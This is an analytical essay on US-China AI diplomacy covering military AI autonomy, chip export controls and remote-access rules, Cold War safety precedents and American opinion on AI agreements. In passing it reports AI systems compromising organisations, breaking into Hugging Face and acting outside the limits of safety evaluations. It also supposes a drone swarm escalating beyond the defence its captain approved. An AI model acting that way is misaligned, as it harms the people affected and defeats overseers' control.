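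Suppose the software traces the attacking drones to a Chinese vessel 15 kilometres away, classifies it as part of the attack and sinks it. Sailors die, and the two countries may be at war. The exemption for defending ships would no longer apply, because the target has a crew. But it is unclear whether the swarm broke the Shenzhen understanding. The captain approved only a defence against drones. The defence became a major military operation when the swarm selected the vessel as a target, and by then there was no time for anyone to approve it.

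Beijing could not tell from outside whether the swarm had acted alone, because it would look the same on radar as one under close supervision. Very fast firing would suggest that nobody had approved each shot, but an officer might have approved them all at once. The destroyer's own records might settle the matter, but American officers would hardly give them to China during a crisis, since the records would also show how to defeat the swarm. Even if they did, Chinese officers would suspect a forgery.

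Human involvement would not guarantee a better decision. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The captain had only minutes to decide and gave the order to fire.

### Is the norm worth having?

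Those who consider the Shenzhen understanding empty can point out that neither military has to change anything to comply. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC that competition for AI supremacy would not affect it. That is plausible, because the promise so far prevents nothing. The promise could do harm if politicians treated it as a reason not to seek firmer rules.

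A promise by both governments that a human is always involved could also make an accident more dangerous. If an American AI weapon sank a Chinese ship by mistake, Chinese leaders would have more reason to think that an American had ordered the attack. Washington would have to admit either that someone gave the order or that it had broken its promise.

Supporters have a better case than these objections suggest, because a norm can influence the side that adopts it. An American officer who wants a slower, safer system can cite the president's promise, and Congress can turn it into law, as the Senate committee tried to do with nuclear launch. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* recommends such safeguards in the defence bill. A public promise also makes it harder for a government to blame a machine for an attack. These benefits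 do not depend on inspections, but they are probably smaller in China, where officers and legislators have less freedom to hold a leader to his word.

The nuclear commitment is worth keeping even in its narrow form, since it rules out the worst use of AI and requires almost no sacrifice from either side. The conventional commitment would be more useful if it covered actions the other side could observe. The two governments could promise, for example, that automatic defences would never attack a crewed ship or aircraft unless an officer had chosen that target. China could not check the software, but it would know at once that it had lost a ship, and could ask which officer had given the order. Such a rule would fit well in the memorandum on crisis communication that the two militaries plan to sign. Commanders would take on some extra risk, because a crewed vessel can launch drones faster than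 an officer can decide whether to sink it.

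## Can safety talks be kept apart from the dispute over chips?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side of the AI dialogue, and his department also wrote the newest restrictions on China's access to AI chips. Officially the two subjects are separate. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the September talks in New York left out chip controls. But Chinese negotiators discussing shared risks with the Treasury are still dealing with a department whose policy is meant to hold their companies back.

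### From the 2022 rules to the H200 licences

Under American export controls, exporters need a licence to send chips above a set level of performance to certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, sets that level. The rules also cover chips made in Taiwan, because their makers use American technology. How strict the controls are depends partly on the performance level and partly on whether officials normally grant or refuse licences.

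The first rules, in October 2022, restricted advanced chips and the equipment for making them. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains why they covered the whole country and not just its armed forces. Under China's policy of "military-civil fusion", the military can always use the best commercial AI, so the United States had no practical way to cut off only the armed forces.

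The rules had gaps. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that BIS relied too heavily on how fast chips exchange data with each other, which manufacturers could easily adjust, and underestimated what a company could do with many weaker chips. Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. BIS closed that gap in October 2023. It updated the rules again in December 2024 and added 140 companies and other organisations to its trade blacklist, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

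President Trump has been more willing to sell. He dropped Biden's plan for worldwide chip licensing in May 2025, and that December he said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a more capable relative of the H100. The formal rule appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. Officials had previously refused almost all such applications, and would now judge each one separately. Among other conditions:

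- Nvidia could ship China no more than half as many H200s as it had shipped to American customers.
- An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment.
- Buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

The United States also charged a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the country. None of the conditions required Beijing to do anything about AI safety.

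### The rule of 16 November 2026

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent one abroad. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, BIS had not treated cloud computing as an export for nearly twenty years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a "path of least resistance" around the controls. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this route, but the Senate had not passed it.

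BIS issued a new rule without waiting for the Senate. Under the rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China. Suppliers also now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies on a significant scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

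"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 760 chips could repeat DeepSeek V3's training run in just under four months. A company can therefore do useful work under the rule, but it can't train frontier models unless it can combine chips from several unconnected sites.

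The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect, awkwardly, on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In September, Bessent had told Curi and Caputo that he was open to discussing how to avoid "bifurcation of our two systems". Chinese companies that lose access to rented American chips will have more reason to build on Huawei's.

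American politics may explain the rule's date better than diplomacy. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the previous week after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, is suspected of diverting chips to China. Nvidia reinstated Huang a week after the rule appeared, and a Justice Department official has said there is no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

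### How much China wants the H200

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that there had been a "paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s" because China was trying to build its own chips. He said China was "probably many years behind" and that the H200 was still the best chip it could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne.

He is right that few chips had arrived by the summer. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had told Congress the same. But the delay was not mainly due to a shortage of willing buyers. Washington had approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Beijing restricted imports even as Chinese companies needed more computing power. James (2026),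 in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, dates the first approved deliveries to August.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion buys only 80,000 H200s if each costs about $30,000, as an H100 did in 2025. Nvidia may not have counted the stored chips as sold, or the Reuters figure may be too high. Even 80,000 H200s would equal the computing power of Huawei's Horinger site, and 600,000 would provide more than seven times as much.

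Chinese companies want American chips, but the Chinese government wants them to buy Chinese ones. This difference matters for any bargain because the government, not the companies, would sign it.

### Controls as leverage

Supporters of the export controls argue that Beijing has less reason to negotiate if it can already buy whatever chips it wants. Bessent says Beijing is talking only because the United States is ahead. If Washington lifted the controls first, it would have little left to offer in exchange for a limit on dangerous training.

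The controls also produce records that inspectors would need. Applicants for an H200 licence must list remote users connected with China, and the November rule requires overseas data centers to identify the customers they serve there. An agreement based on counting chips would be easier to check if officials already knew who owned and used most of them.

Both points have limits. The records are American, so Beijing could not use them to check American data centers, and they omit Huawei's chips. The controls give Washington leverage only if it might relax them in return for concessions, and few members of Congress seem willing to do that. Some senators want Congress to review licences for advanced chips, which would make it harder for a president to promise those licences.

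### Controls as the obstacle

Critics think the controls damage the relationship that an agreement would need. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, who on 17 November called the new rule "typical economic coercion" that ran counter to the two sides' common understandings. The Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry said which understanding Washington had broken. But a Chinese official who argues for opening data centers to inspectors will find it harder to persuade colleagues who can point to a rule that took effect during a summit.

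The critics' stronger argument is that China may learn to supply its own chips. In September 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, although the controls were supposed to hold Chinese factories at 14 to 16 nanometres. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the October 2023 rules as a bet that time was on America's side even as China hurried to replace American technology. If Washington loses that bet, it will lose its leverage, and much of China's computing power will come from factories that no foreign inspector can enter.

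However, Beijing made chip production a national goal in its Made in China 2025 plan, seven years before the first of these controls. It also kept H200s out after Washington offered to sell them. The controls have probably made China's push to produce its own chips more urgent, but relaxing them now would not end it.

### Keeping chips out of the talks

Sheehan wants the dialogue to continue but says it must never become a negotiation in which China offers more safety in exchange for chips. Making advanced AI safe is a complicated, changing problem, and a government that works on it only as a concession will do so half-heartedly. If Chinese officials want only that trade, Sheehan would have the Americans walk away.

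This argument is persuasive for testing and accident reports. An engineer who is paid to look for faults but doesn't want to find any can run many useless tests, and a foreign official would struggle to prove they were useless. Rewarding Beijing for safety work would also teach it to withhold precautions it would otherwise take in its own interest. Washington, too, might start to treat its own safety work as something to trade.

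The argument is weaker for limits that a country would not choose alone. If Beijing gave up a training run that it believed to be safe and profitable, it could reasonably ask for something in return. It would matter less whether Beijing really cared about the danger, because inspectors can count chips without knowing anyone's motives. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus for now, so the proposal does not have to solve this problem, but a treaty would have to.

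### Chips as payment for verified limits

Belfield's chip agreement, which would make safety standards a condition of buying the best chips, comes closest to a direct trade. The best argument for such a trade is that it gives the weaker side a reason to accept a limit that would otherwise keep it in second place. Chinese companies would get computing power, foreign inspectors would learn where that computing power was, and American companies would gain a large market.

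Washington could deliver the chips in instalments and stop if China cheated, but it could not take back those already delivered, so the strength of its threat would depend on what Beijing still expected to receive. Suppose Beijing expected to gain ten times as much from cheating as from one quarter's deliveries. It would comply only while it expected more than ten further quarterly deliveries, or two and a half years' worth. By then Huawei might have made the American chips less valuable to China, which would weaken the deal.

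Safety conditions would be easier to enforce on rented chips than on sold ones. The owner of a data center in Malaysia, for example, can monitor what its machines are doing and cut off a customer the same day. Until November, Chinese companies could rent such machines in large numbers without making any promises about safety. Washington now has to decide which of these rentals to license, and it could in principle attach safety conditions, such as notice of very large training runs.

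Neither government has proposed trading chips for safety commitments, and each has made such a deal harder. Washington let China buy H200s in return for a share of the sales revenue, with no safety terms. Beijing has shown that it may turn the H200 down, so the United States would probably have to offer something better. Bessent says Trump has refused to allow that. American policy also changes too often for Beijing to rely on deliveries several years away.

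### Distillation, smuggling and hacking

Each government also accuses the other of misconduct, or denies it, in ways that make any of these arrangements harder to defend at home.

*Distillation* is the newest complaint. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Three American agencies made a wider accusation in September, which China called groundless. Anthropic's claim is plausible, because a company can see when thousands of accounts send similar questions, but Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders cannot inspect its logs. It is even harder to tell how much the Chinese models gained, since their developers also do capable research. Calling it theft goes further than the evidence, because breaking a company's terms of service is not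 the same as stealing its model.

Chip smuggling is better documented. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, far below the MIRI team's estimate of 100,000 to 1 million. The low end of that range is believable if prosecutors have found only a small part of the trade, but court cases cannot confirm it. According to PBS News, Huang testified in the Senate on 3 December 2026 that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled.

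Beijing disputes the law more than the facts. Guo called the American rules "long-arm jurisdiction" that interfered with normal trade between China and other countries. A Chinese company that buys a chip in Malaysia may break American rules without breaking Chinese ones. The rules on renting chips are even less clear, and Morrison Foerster considers some of the government's statements about the legality of earlier rentals open to dispute.

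The United States and China almost certainly hack each other. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had spent years inside the networks of American power, water and transport companies. A Chinese government cybersecurity centre called this an American fabrication. The evidence against Volt Typhoon is stronger than a simple accusation, because American allies joined in publishing technical details. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the attacks at a private meeting in Geneva. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's national time.

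These disputes affect safety talks differently. A hacking accusation gives each side a reason to keep its engineers silent. But the talks could cover distillation, because a copied model may keep the original's dangerous abilities and lose its safeguards, and Chinese developers will face the same problem when others copy their models.

### Chip decisions and safety talks by date

If chip disputes regularly wrecked safety talks, or concessions on chips produced them, the dates should show some pattern.

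| Date | Chips and related disputes | Talks on AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Washington requires licences for the H20, a weaker chip made for China | None since Geneva in May 2024 |
| July–August 2025 | Washington allows H20 sales again, for 15% of the revenue | None |
| September–October 2025 | Washington extends its trade blacklist to subsidiaries, Beijing restricts rare earths, and both then suspend these measures | Trump and Xi meet in Busan but do not revive the AI talks |
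| December 2025–January 2026 | Washington opens H200 sales | None until Trump and Xi agree to a dialogue in May |
| August 2026 | Beijing admits the first H200s | Talks follow on 20 September |
| 8 September 2026 | American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distillation | Talks go ahead 12 days later |
| 16–19 November 2026 | Washington restricts rented chips | Trump and Xi meet, but neither side announces the official round due that month |

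The H200 decision came four months before the agreement to hold a dialogue and may have improved the mood, but the timing alone does not show that it led to the agreement. The decision was probably not made in exchange for talks, since Beijing then kept most of the chips out. Looser rules on the H20 had led to no AI talks in 2025.

The November restrictions are the most likely to have harmed the talks, because no official round is known to have followed them. But the governments had not announced a date for the next round before BIS filed the rule, so planning may already have been behind schedule. The leaders still met, and Bessent returned reporting an understanding on military AI. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new curbs to test the détente in the coming months.

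When Beijing cancels talks in protest, it usually says so. In July 2024, it suspended discussions on nuclear arms control and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. It has not announced a similar suspension of AI talks over chips, and the two ministries that attacked the November rule did not mention the AI dialogue. When Washington widened its blacklist in 2025, Beijing retaliated by restricting rare earth exports, which hurt American manufacturers far more than a cancelled meeting would have.

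No public evidence shows that a chip decision in 2025 or 2026 ended, delayed or produced a safety talk. The record is short, though, and the talks have so far required little of either side. Governments can easily keep a hotline for warnings apart from a trade dispute, but a limit on training would be much harder to separate because it would restrict what each country could do with its chips.

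## When have rivals cooperated on safety, and do those conditions hold?

Washington and Moscow agreed on several safety measures while each aimed thousands of nuclear weapons at the other, and some of these measures outlasted the Soviet Union. Washington and Beijing have a poorer record. They have set up lines of communication and exchanged promises, but Beijing has repeatedly cut off contact over Taiwan, and the promise that required the most of Beijing held for only a year or two. Comparing these cases gives some idea of which AI agreements could last, though there are too few cases to prove much.

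### Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode a letter from Nikita Khrushchev, and he announced the final settlement over the radio to save time. Eight months later the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter line. Neither gave up much to get it. They encrypted the messages with a commercial Norwegian machine, so neither had to reveal its own codes, and they needed no inspectors because each side would soon notice if the line stopped working. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* during the Six-Day War, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft flying towards the area were only going to investigate. Later governments modernised the line and kept it after the Soviet Union collapsed.

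A US-Soviet agreement of September 1971 is probably the closest precedent for the AI incident channel. Each government promised to tell the other immediately about any accident or unauthorised act that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. That gave officials a threshold for calling, whereas the AI channel has no publicly known threshold. Both governments also promised to keep improving their safeguards against unauthorised launches, though nobody could check whether they did.

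The Americans had already tried to help with those safeguards. In the early 1960s they began fitting some weapons with *permissive action links*, coded locks that stop anyone without the code from setting them off. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea publicly in December 1962, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about it. Washington shared the idea but not the designs, and it lost nothing by doing so, because a lock that stopped a rogue Soviet officer would not make the weapon more useful to Soviet leaders. It is hard to know how much the disclosure mattered, since those leaders had their own reasons to keep generals from launching without permission.

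American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, sometimes pointed guns at each other and occasionally collided. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* scraped against Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. In the Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972, both sides promised to keep their ships well clear of each other, signal their intentions and stop practising attacks on each other's ships. Neither navy gave up a ship or a mission, and the agreement left out submerged submarines. Captains could see a breach from the bridge, and officers from both navies met regularly to review complaints.

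Dangerous encounters became less common, though in February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The meetings continued, with some delays, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of a Korean airliner. One likely reason is that naval officers ran them and had practical business to discuss regardless of political disputes.

The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1973, achieved far less than the hotline, though it sounds far more important. The Soviets had wanted both countries to renounce nuclear weapons against each other. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thought this would dismantle NATO's strategy, and spent more than a year turning the proposal into what he called "a somewhat banal statement that our objective was peace". Each side promised not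 to threaten force in ways that endangered peace, and to consult the other urgently if nuclear war seemed possible. During that October's Arab-Israeli war, Brezhnev threatened to act alone in the region, and American officials put their forces on higher alert without first consulting Moscow. The agreement has no end date, so on paper it has lasted as well as the hotline, but Kissinger doubted that it had been worth the effort.

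The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale. Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, so the United States gave up nothing more by signing the convention in 1972. It accepted a text with no inspections. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet leaders then expanded their programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

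The Americans thought these weapons had little military use and underestimated how much the Soviet military wanted them. American officials could make the same mistake with AI. For example, an official who sees no value in letting software launch nuclear weapons may be right to think Xi agrees, but should not assume that every Chinese commander feels the same about every weapon.

### Washington and Beijing

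American and Chinese defence ministers signed a maritime agreement in January 1998, after a tense encounter between an American carrier group and a Chinese submarine in 1994 and a crisis over Taiwan in 1995 and 1996. It set up regular talks between the two militaries on safety at sea and in the air, but unlike the Soviet agreement it contained no rules for captains. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days, and American officials complained that at first nobody in Beijing answered their calls.

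The American and Chinese militaries added voluntary rules for close encounters in 2014. Even so, the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous ten years. China objects to American surveillance near its coast and wants the flights to feel dangerous, so the intercepts were not simply a failure to communicate. Chinese commanders gain something from the risk of a collision, which Soviet and American captains mostly wanted to avoid.

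In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled the maritime talks and two other military channels. The channels were still closed when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Biden and Xi restored the contacts in November 2023. That month, officials also held the first US-China talks on nuclear arms control in nearly five years, but Beijing suspended those in July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, before a second round.

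The 2015 pledge on hacking required more of Beijing. Washington had charged five Chinese officers with commercial hacking, discovered that intruders had stolen the personnel records of millions of federal employees, and signaled that it would impose sanctions. With sanctions imminent, Xi promised at the White House that China would not steal trade secrets online to benefit its companies. President Obama made the same promise, but the United States said it had never done this, so only China had to change.

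Neither side could inspect the other's hackers, though American companies could monitor their own networks. The security company FireEye found in 2016 that successful Chinese break-ins had fallen sharply. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, a year before the pledge, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces at the time, so the pledge may explain only part of it. In November 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said publicly that China was well outside the limits of the agreement. Relations had become much worse by then, and the threat of sanctions carried little weight once the trade war had started.

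### Six conditions and nine cases

These cases suggest six conditions that may help a safety agreement between rivals to last:

- Both sides have seen the danger for themselves.
- The agreement costs neither side much power relative to the other.
- Both leaders support it.
- Each side has an organisation that can carry it out.
- The checks are strong enough for the temptation to cheat.
- Other quarrels cannot easily interrupt it.

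The ratings below are rough judgments. The last two rows apply the same conditions to AI.

| Case | Danger seen | Little relative loss | Leaders' support | Organisations | Adequate checks | Protected from quarrels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lasted |
| Weapon locks, 1960s | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | None needed | Yes | Effect unclear |
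| Accident notices, 1971 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Lasted |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Lasted |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Partly | Not for Moscow | In public | No | No | Yes | Moscow cheated |
| Prevention of Nuclear War, 1973 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Little effect |
| Maritime talks, 1998 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Interrupted |
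| Cyber pledge, 2015 | Mostly by Washington | Not for Beijing | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Held briefly |
| Nuclear talks, 2023 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | None needed | No | One round |
| *AI incident channel* | Partly | Yes | Yes | Not yet | Partly | No | Too early to say |
| *Limit on AI training* | Partly | No | No | No | Not yet | No | Not under negotiation |

Leaders' support is a poor predictor of whether an agreement will last, because the 1973 agreement and the cyber pledge both had it and did not last. Protection from other disputes looks more important, since every agreement that lasted had it and none of the three Chinese cases did. But Beijing often suspends talks in protest, so the table may only show that agreements with Moscow were easier to maintain than agreements with Beijing.

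Nine cases are too few to settle this, because six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways. Several of the Soviet agreements also came from the same few years of better relations, so they are hardly independent tests. It is also easy to find a missing condition once one knows that an agreement failed.

The list also leans towards successes, because historians tend to study agreements that were reached. It leaves out failures such as the 1946 US offer to put nuclear technology under an international authority and then destroy its own bombs. Moscow refused because it would have had to accept inspections and give up its bomb project while the Americans still had their bombs. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that each side let the other photograph its territory from the air, and Khrushchev rejected this as spying. Both proposals would have required the Soviet Union to give up more than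 the United States, which supports the condition about relative power.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 counts against that condition. Under it, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. Each side let the other's inspectors live beside a missile factory, and the treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States left and accused Russia of cheating. So rivals can sometimes accept real and unequal losses if the checks are good and their leaders want a deal. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted one badly, partly for economic reasons. Supporters of an AI treaty can fairly cite this case, but they would need a leader in a similar position in Washington or Beijing, and a way of counting that works as well for AI as it did for missiles.

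### What the record suggests for AI

The AI accidents of 2026 look more like the collisions at sea than the Cuban crisis. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, Anthropic found that its models had compromised three organisations in July, and testers caught both Google's Gemini and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 acting outside the intended limits of safety evaluations. Engineers in both countries have seen a mild form of the danger, but nobody has yet seen an AI system escape control and kill large numbers of people or nearly start a war. The collisions led the navies to follow procedures but not to build fewer ships, and AI accidents on the present scale will probably have a similar effect.

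An incident channel requires each side to give up about as little as the hotline did. The two governments can also share test methods without giving up much if they choose carefully what to share. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) would let them compare how to organise *red teams*, people who try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix it, but not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or the specialist biological knowledge they feed into models. The Americans drew much the same line when they shared the idea of a weapon lock but kept the designs to themselves.

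A limit on training would be harder to agree on, because both governments regard frontier models as a source of power. The 1987 missile treaty suggests that such a limit is still possible, but by then the United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating about missiles for almost twenty years and had satellites that could detect the launchers.

An AI agreement would be harder to implement and verify than the 1972 US-Soviet naval agreement. The navies owned the ships, whereas private companies own the AI models. Both captains knew when their ships collided, but a government might never find out that an AI agent had entered its networks. The other government could keep quiet about it, as Moscow did about the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

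The understanding on military decisions that Bessent reported from Shenzhen looks most like the 1973 agreement, since it is a broad promise with no organisation to turn it into rules. If the comparison holds, the understanding will have little effect in the first crisis that tests it. The 1972 agreement, which specified exactly what captains had to stop doing, is a better model for the planned memorandum between the two militaries.

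Both AI rows are weakest on protection from other quarrels. Beijing cut the military channels in 2022 partly because Washington valued them, and the more American officials praise the AI channel, the more useful suspending it becomes. Chinese officials have also compared crisis rules to giving a speeding driver a seat belt, because they think the rules make it safer for American forces to operate near China. That reasoning applies less well to AI, because an accident could start with a Chinese model as easily as an American one, and Beijing would lose warnings too if it closed the line. Still, the line would be less likely to be cut if the two governments agreed now to keep it open whenever they suspended other talks, and assigned it to technical staff who do not also negotiate tariffs.

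### Why the talks resumed in 2026

Trump and Xi did not revive the AI talks when they met in Busan in October 2025, but less than seven months later, in Beijing, they agreed to do so. The American officials who explained the change mostly cited shared dangers and the American lead in AI. In May, Bessent said his job was to find the combination that allowed "the most innovation and the highest level of safety", according to Lawder. In September, he told Curi and Caputo that the talks would cover both open and closed models, which matters because most Chinese models are open.

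Beijing gave a broader reason. According to Xinhua, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in May that the two leading AI powers needed to work together to promote the technology's development and improve its governance. Curi and Caputo reported that in mid-September, just before the New York talks, the ministry rejected American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering". So the Chinese government entered the talks without publicly accepting the argument that American safety advocates consider most urgent.

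Analysts have inferred other causes. Singer, writing the day before the Beijing summit, pointed to advances in AI models. Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Bessent had told banks to prepare for attacks. Chinese models would probably soon be able to find such flaws too. Singer also saw a change in China since the Geneva talks, where its delegation had mainly wanted export controls lifted. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's.

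This explanation fits the dates well. Neither model had been released when Trump and Xi met in Busan, and both were in the news before the two leaders met in Beijing. It also fits Bessent's first proposal, a protocol to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists.

The publicised accidents cannot explain the May agreement, because OpenAI's agents did not break into Hugging Face until July. But they could explain why, by September, Bessent was proposing that the governments warn each other about AI incidents, a subject much less prominent in May. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) likewise attributed AI's prominence on the September agenda to concern about catastrophic risks.

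The trade truce was probably necessary for AI talks but not sufficient. No AI talks took place for more than six months after the two governments reached the truce in Busan. But it kept their negotiators in regular contact, and an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that officials gave AI to the trade teams because those teams had a relatively frequent and stable channel. The same analysis predicts that the AI talks will therefore lean towards trade questions, including export controls. Roytburg reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, so Beijing may have had a reason to keep talking that was unrelated to safety. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) reports that the leaders extended the truce by only two months at the September summit.

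Trump's relations with Xi are the hardest factor to assess. The two men planned an unusual number of meetings for 2026, and officials preparing a summit look for something their leaders can announce. A dialogue on AI would be easy to announce. Trump also praises Xi often and likes to deal with him directly, but he felt much the same about Xi in 2025, when nothing happened on AI, so their friendship alone does little to explain whether the two countries cooperate on it.

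Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators said Washington wanted the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. The July partnerships cannot have caused an agreement made in May. Bessent says Beijing is talking because it is behind. Each side thus tells its own public that the other agreed to talk out of weakness, which at least makes it easier for both to keep talking.

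Most likely, the new models gave the two governments something to discuss, the truce and the summits gave them an occasion, and the summer's accidents made the discussion more specific. With only one case, nobody can show that any of these was essential.

### Whether Americans would accept an agreement

American voters want their country to lead in AI, and many also want stricter rules. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people strongly agreed that American leadership was important. The question did not cover what people would give up for it. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 poll in which voters had to choose, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

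Voters' low expectations of AI may help explain this choice. In February, Change Research asked 1,741 registered voters how AI would affect their lives within five years. Seventy percent expected their lives to become somewhat or very different. Of those, 43% expected the change to be negative and 25% expected it to be positive, or about 30% and 18% of all respondents.

A poll described in March in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) points the same way. More people supported AI guardrails than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. But the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants protection from AI, commissioned the poll. Almost everyone also likes the idea of "guardrails" in the abstract, and support tends to fall once specific rules are named.

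None of this shows support for a deal with Beijing, because a person who wants strict American rules may still expect China to break a treaty. Surveys suggest that Americans favour some kinds of cooperation with China more than others. The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026) reported that most favoured working with China on diplomatic issues that affect both countries, in a survey that the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, carried out in June 2025, soon after Trump's large tariff increases. But American Compass, a conservative think tank, found most Americans sceptical of sharing technology with China. An incident channel therefore looks easy to defend to these voters, but an exchange of test methods would be harder, because opponents could easily describe it as giving China American technology.

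The best evidence on public support for treaties concerns weapons. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, presented people with arguments for and against a treaty that would ban lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. One argument against the treaty was that enemies might use such weapons anyway. In the end 74% favoured it, including 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats, down from 81% overall in 2024. This method shows opinion after people have thought about both sides, which is more useful than a quick answer, but a real campaign would not give both sides equal time.

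An experiment by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, published in 2016, gives a reason for caution about that result. He varied what Americans read about autonomous weapons before asking their opinion. Those who read that other countries or armed groups might develop the weapons were significantly more willing to support developing them. Treaty supporters would therefore have to convince the public that inspectors could detect cheating.

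A president's reputation can also affect public support for cooperation. In survey experiments by Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks, Americans reacted better to a hypothetical president's peaceful gestures towards a rival country when the president was a hawk, because they had more confidence that the policy was sensible. This fits the familiar idea that only an anti-communist like Nixon could go to China. On that evidence, Trump could win public support for an AI agreement with Xi more easily than most Democrats could, if he wanted one.

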